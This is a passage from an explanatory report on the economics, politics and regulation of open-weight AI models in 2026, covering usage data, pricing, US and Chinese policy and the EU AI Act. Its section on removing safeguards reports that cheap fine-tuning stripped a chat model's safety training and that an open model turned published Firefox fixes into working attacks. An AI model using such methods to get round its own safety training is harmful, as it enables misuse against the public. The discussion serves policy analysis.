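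A company that now uses Claude Fable 5 pays $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the same mixture of tokens costs $20 per million, and two constantly busy agents cost about $35 an hour. If Ergo did the work well enough, the company could save money by renting a server for $24 an hour, but a host would run Ergo for the same two agents for $2.60 an hour.

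Most of the saving therefore comes from switching models, and owning the hardware usually makes sense for other reasons. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42% of businesses ran open models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive work. A company that uses a hosted open model still sends its data to an outside provider.

### Who uses open models

OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, publishes the most detailed usage data. Taboga estimates how many tokens it handled in three separate weeks, and how many went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

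| Week beginning | All models | Closed models of the four | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The four companies' share barely changed in the year after R1, then fell sharply within six months. But their closed models handled nearly forty times as many tokens as at the start, so open models grew mainly by attracting new use. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that handled the most tokens in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had made seven of them. DeepSeek overtook Google in the number of requests that month, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

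These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter. They leave out ChatGPT and other chatbots, companies that buy directly from a developer, and models that people run themselves. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market for hosted language models in 2025, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025). Its customers chose a service that makes switching between models easy, so they are probably more willing than most to try cheap ones.

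Counting tokens also makes open models look more widely used, because they handle a disproportionate share of coding and agent work, where one task can consume many tokens (Business Standard, 2026). In July, Mozilla put open models at roughly a third of use but only 4% of revenue.

Downloads are an even rougher guide to use, because a company's software may download the same file many times, while one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded were general-purpose models less than a year old, which suggests that users adopt new releases quickly.

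In a survey of about 1,400 developers that SlashData ran for Mozilla, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These groups add up to 100%, so the percentages evidently cover only developers who already use AI models.

The detailed answers give some support to Mozilla's view that tooling explains the 12-point gap in production use. Larger companies did no better with open models than smaller companies did. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about operational problems than those who still used them, but no more about cost or compliance.

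### Why buyers stay with closed models

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter's data from 2025, when closed models still handled 80% of tokens and earned over 95% of revenue. Closed models cost about six times as much as open ones on average. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' benchmark performance at release and usually caught up within months. Many customers nevertheless used a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks.

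Nagle and Yue simulated moving those customers to the better open models, which cut their average price by more than 70%. Scaled up to a $35.1 billion market, the estimated saving for 2025 was $24.8 billion. Other methods gave estimates from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

Nagle and Yue suggest that these buyers were paying for things that benchmarks and prices leave out, such as trust in a supplier or the convenience of not switching, but their data could not show which mattered most. Taboga notes that a company that has built its work around Claude Code or Codex has to redo permissions, connections to other software and its own tests if it switches. Banks and hospitals also need a supplier who will sign a contract and accept liability, and a downloaded file does not come with one.

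The $24.8 billion estimate probably overstates how much money was wasted. It depends on benchmark scores, and open models have tended to do worse on private tests and long tasks, so some buyers were paying for better results. The simulation also assumes hosts could take on all the extra work at the same price. Moonshot's capacity shortage in July 2026 and DeepSeek's price rise in August make that doubtful.

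OpenRouter's study, *State of AI* (2026), found that large price differences affected demand only weakly. Customers used closed models for more valuable work and open ones for large volumes of cheaper work. The four American companies' share later fell, which shows that these habits can change. Taboga mentions the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

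### Who gained

Hosting companies can sell open models without paying to train them, though they compete with others selling the same models. Chip makers benefited more clearly. Nvidia's share price fell 17% after R1's release because investors thought developers would need fewer chips, but its quarterly revenue then rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. According to Taboga, revenue rose because cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them.

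Open developers' share prices can fall when a competitor releases a new model. Zhipu's shares fell 35% and MiniMax's fell 17% between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the launch of Kimi K3. Taboga cautions that other news affected markets on those days. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also release open models but have other large businesses, fell about 1%.

Lower prices have helped businesses that use AI, but some examples are less clear than they seem. UC Today reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running models by 73% when it moved to open models served with vLLM, a free program. Stripe now handles 50 million requests a day with a third of the graphics chips it used before. Since it already had those chips, some of the saving must come from better serving software rather than from dropping a closed supplier.

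Open releases gave researchers access that no API had offered. For example, studies of what reinforcement learning adds to a base model needed base models that researchers could train and could sample thousands of times.

Evidence of how open models are used in poorer countries and for languages with few speakers is mostly anecdotal. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that made them. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. A commercial API would have served neither group well. But these are small, specialised models, so they do not show that frontier language models have reached the same people.

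*Beyond the Binary* cites a GitHub report that found a surge in contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America in 2024, but the report linked this only indirectly to open AI tools. Mozilla's survey can't show whether the link holds in Africa, because its regional results have no category for the continent. A $2,500 graphics card costs more than a year's average income in the poorest countries, so most people there would need a hosted model or a very small one.

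### Free chatbots

Most people who have used a frontier model for free have done so through a chatbot rather than by downloading the model. DeepSeek offered R1 in a free app, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store within a week of the model's release. Many people who tried R1 that month therefore used it much as they would have used ChatGPT, on DeepSeek's servers and under DeepSeek's terms.

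OpenAI reserved its reasoning models for paying customers until 31 January 2025, when it gave free users access to o3-mini. Altman had announced the change on 23 January, three days after R1's release. Microsoft made o1 free in its Copilot assistant on 29 January. OpenAI reported that o3-mini scored 79.6% on AIME 2024 at medium effort, almost the same as R1.

R1 may well explain why OpenAI gave free users access to o3-mini, although the company did not say so. If it does, many people who never used an open model benefited from R1. R1 does not explain the launch itself, because OpenAI had already shown o3-mini in December and planned to release it around the end of January.

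For someone with an ordinary phone and a few questions a day, a free chatbot is a better choice than running an open-weight model. It needs no extra hardware or technical skill, and the developer pays for the computation. But free users can send only a limited number of messages, and the developer can change or withdraw the model. They also cannot build a product on it or use it offline, and OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in some countries, including China.

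A developer can also raise prices for businesses while keeping its chatbot free. Liu notes that when DeepSeek raised its API prices in August 2026, people could still use V4 Pro free on its website and in its app.

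## What could slow or stop further releases

Nobody can withdraw an open model that people have already downloaded, but a developer may keep its next model closed because it finds that doing so earns more, or because it decides that the weights are too dangerous to publish. Governments can also restrict who may buy, use or export open models.

### Why developers give costly models away

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights a week after it stopped taking new subscribers for lack of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, links the two events in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). He argues that a young company with few chips can spread its model through other companies' data centres while still selling subscriptions and API access. US export controls have limited Chinese developers' supply of advanced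 chips since 2022. Chan thinks this makes publishing weights more attractive to them but does not fully explain why they do it.

Chip makers and cloud companies earn money whichever model a customer runs, which gives them a simpler reason to support open models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for serving K3, although eight of AMD's MI355X chips can hold the weights (Zhang, 2026, *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*). Data-centre products brought in $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, and Amazon tuned Ergo for the chips it rents out.

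A developer can also profit from hosting its own open model if it runs the model more cheaply than other hosts. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, cite an outside estimate that DeepSeek's gross margin on tokens is as high as 90%, thanks to its efficient serving software. That margin excludes research and training costs. DeepSeek published the software in October 2026, so other hosts may soon have similar costs.

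The incentives to release open weights can change. Moonshot would rely less on outside hosts if it had enough chips of its own, and its licence already requires large hosts to negotiate with it. Meta's reasons for giving Llama away weakened once it wanted to sell access to its models.

### Holding back the best version

In spring 2026 Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) each launched models that customers could use only as a hosted service. Both had been among the most regular publishers of open weights, and both continued to publish them. Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 later in the year. Alibaba had kept its largest "Max" models closed since early 2025 while releasing many smaller ones.

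A company that holds back its best model can still follow the pattern that began with GPT-3 by later releasing an open model that matches an earlier closed one. Meta sold Muse Spark 1.2 for 71 days before it released an open version. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b less than four months after the comparable o4-mini.

DeepSeek took 130 days to follow o1-preview because it had to build a comparable model. A company that already owns the stronger model instead chooses how long to wait before releasing an open version, and can wait longer if the closed version sells well. It can also leave particular abilities out of the open version, as Moonshot tried to do with hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open model may therefore catch up on an index of general ability even though its developer has deliberately weakened it in one field.

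One company's retreat matters less if others keep publishing, since users need only one strong developer to keep releasing better models, and new developers have appeared. According to Brand and Lambert, the highest-ranked open model on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026 was MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, a company best known for its phones. Xiaomi had reused the base model of its previous version and spent much more on reinforcement learning. The American start-up Reflection released its Beam model under the Apache 2.0 licence, without the special terms that Meta and Moonshot now attach. A chip shortage or a government order that affected every Chinese developer at once would be more serious than a change of strategy at Alibaba.

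### Removing the safeguards

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't refuse requests, suspend accounts or fix failed safeguards on copies that other people run, as it could with a closed model. Users can also easily undo the model's safety training. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used a fine-tuning method called LoRA on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. With one graphics chip and less than $200, they made it comply with nearly all the harmful requests in their tests.

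Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model instead. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The finished models resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so the method does not protect against a user who can find the right documents.

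Filtering training data probably works less well against hacking, which uses the same skills as ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking ability after Moonshot filtered the data for its later training.

Evidence supported the concern about hacking by October 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Publishing a fix can therefore help an attacker who has a capable model, unless users get the update quickly.

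Closed developers had already restricted some of their models for this reason. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On 12 June the US Commerce Department required the company to restrict a Mythos model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*. Such restrictions give defenders time only until an open model reaches the same level. In October Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind at hacking.

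### Measuring the added risk

Supporters of open models reply that a dangerous ability matters only to the extent that a release makes it easier to obtain. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out this argument in 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

added risk = expected harm if the weights are public − expected harm if they are not

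Even without the new weights, an attacker could do some harm using a search engine, an older open model, or a closed model whose safeguards they had learned to evade. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of misuse had not compared the risk from open weights with the risk from such alternatives. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights rather than restrict them, because the evidence did not yet justify restrictions.

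Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 in both fields and, at most, slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI treated this as a reason to go ahead with the release.

How much risk a release adds depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. If developers compare each release only with the previous open model, every increase in risk can look small while the total over several years is large. A closed model is also an imperfect baseline, because its developer may notice an attacker and close the account. The argument that a release adds little risk is strongest when another developer has already released a similar model or is about to. For instance, an American company that withheld a model no better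 than Kimi K3 would hardly reduce the risk, since anyone with enough hardware could already run K3.

### Defenders and concentrated control

In July 2026 a large group of companies argued in Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) that open models can improve security. They accept that modified weights are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to detect and rehearse attacks, and that many outside teams can find flaws that one developer would miss. They also warn that if everyone depends on a few closed models, a breach or failure at one supplier could affect them all.

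Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied on 27 July that broad access was at least as likely to favour attackers. He was most worried about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly produce a dangerous virus from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. In software, by contrast, a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, though the Firefox results show that users are exposed until they install the repair. The balance between attack and defence therefore probably differs by field, and the letter contains no measurements to support its more general claim.

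The safeguards on closed models also hinder defenders. Anthropic's safeguards, for instance, redirected many of Claude Fable 5's tasks to a weaker model in one of Moonshot's software tests. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but notes that authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data are legitimate uses of open models. It also expects restrictions would favour large AI companies without keeping advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

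A government can also cut off access more easily when a few suppliers control it. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply chain risk. In June, one department restricted a model with a single order to Anthropic. No official could have done the same to Llama 3.1 once people had copied it. People who mainly fear misuse consider this a major weakness of open weights, but it appeals strongly to those who mainly fear the abuse of power by governments or companies.

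### The July 2026 debate in Washington

The release of Kimi K3 turned these arguments into a political dispute. On 20 July, a few days after the launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute was quoted as claiming that China's gap with the US had closed to "a matter of weeks" (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Raschka's index later put the lag at about three months. According to PPC Land, there were reports the same week that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

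The companies' letter is dated 24 July, and the early version in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* has 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google joined within days and that there were 235 signatories by 2 August. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign.

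The signatories included chip makers, cloud companies and most of the well-known hosts of open models, and many of them would benefit from what they were asking for. But the letter was also easy to sign because it does not mention Chinese models. The signatories ask the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also defend ordinary distillation while accepting targeted measures against unlawful copying. Zhang notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, went further and said that American companies should be allowed to use Chinese models.

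Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban on open-weight AI to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei denied that the company had ever called for one. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would not stop criminals or address a model that China trained in secret for its army. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

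The tests might restrict open models more than Amodei's wording suggests. If a closed model failed, its developer could add filters or limit who may use it. The developer of an open model would have to change the weights in a way that later fine-tuning could not easily reverse, and if that failed, might have to keep them private. Amodei thinks new training methods may help, and would base any restrictions on the test results.

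David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, objected that an agency for approving models would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted that developers would have to queue for approval while their Chinese competitors did not (Fortune, 2026). Amodei had acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the tests would work only if they were global and China took part.

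No general ban followed. In mid-August, SamSearch (2026), a site about government contracts, reported that the administration had begun targeted restrictions. The site also expected limits on federal purchases from companies such as Xiaomi and Tencent, but it is a weak source for such claims. The clearest measure with a published official text is an order that concerns only DeepSeek.

### The order against DeepSeek

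The Department of Homeland Security published the order in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 October 2026. It requires civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they already have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the text, which is dated 24 July, the same day as the industry letter. Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026) also places the order in July, but CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) dates it to 26 June.

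The order is binding. The department issued it under a 2018 law on federal supply chain security, and the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) defines such a removal order as one that requires agencies to remove specified products from their information systems. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

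Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service. It objects that the company collects personal information, stores data on servers in China, and could have to give prompts to the Chinese government. These concerns don't apply to an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own machines without an outside connection. The department also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would affect a downloaded copy too, but the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes include no example of such a problem in the weights.

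The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Brand and Lambert find it unclear whether this includes models that other companies fine-tuned from DeepSeek's models or trained on their outputs. A broad reading could affect American developers. For example, it could exclude some of Nvidia's Nemotron models from federal offices, because Nvidia has relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to train them.

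Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek's models despite the order to remove them from federal systems, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may supply to it but does not forbid anyone to download GLM. A bill in Congress would go further than the DeepSeek order. According to CongressDocket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, it would have officials compile a list of AI from foreign adversaries and update it at least every 180 days.

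### China's draft export rules

Beijing could affect the supply of open models more directly than Washington, because Chinese developers make most of the strongest ones. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing. But Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models since June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

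On 16 October two ministries proposed additions to the catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies are barred or restricted from exporting. The July 2025 version, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), lists prohibited and restricted technologies separately. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list, and 23 of the 40 concern AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited items include the core technology of large models trained on important sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or key infrastructure. A general coding model trained on public text would not obviously fall into either of these two prohibited categories.

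The revision was a proposal, open for comment until 15 November. However, a requirement to register some transfers in advance had applied since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) says the draft export controls would exempt AI technology that has "already entered the public domain" through open source or academic papers. Brand and Lambert instead describe automatic approval for open-source technology, and consider the alarm over the draft overblown. In either case, models that are already public should remain available. It is less clear how the controls would treat a new model, since its weights are not public until the developer releases them. If the first release counts as an export, officials could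 delay or block it.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but excludes access through APIs. A developer unsure whether it could publish a model could therefore still sell access to foreigners, which would strengthen the commercial case for hosted-only models. Moonshot still released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the ministries published the draft.

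### The EU's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act is already law, and it places fewer duties on the developers of some open models. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on the model. A developer is exempt from both duties if it publishes the weights, information about the model's architecture and instructions for use under a licence that allows anyone to freely use, modify and redistribute the model. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content.

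The EU AI Act's open-source exemption does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Article 51 presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are open.

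The formula for training compute shows which models are likely to cross that line. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is well above it. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so it reaches the threshold at:

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) = 1.6 × 10¹³ tokens

That is 16 trillion tokens, only slightly more than the 15.5 trillion Moonshot used for K2. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in October 2026 under the MIT License, has only 16 billion active parameters and would need about 104 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, so it probably stays below it and keeps the exemption. K3's terms for large hosts would probably disqualify it from the exemption at any size, as with Muse Spark Open.

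The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that does not want to comply can withhold its licence from Europeans, as Meta did with Llama 4, and release the weights everywhere else.
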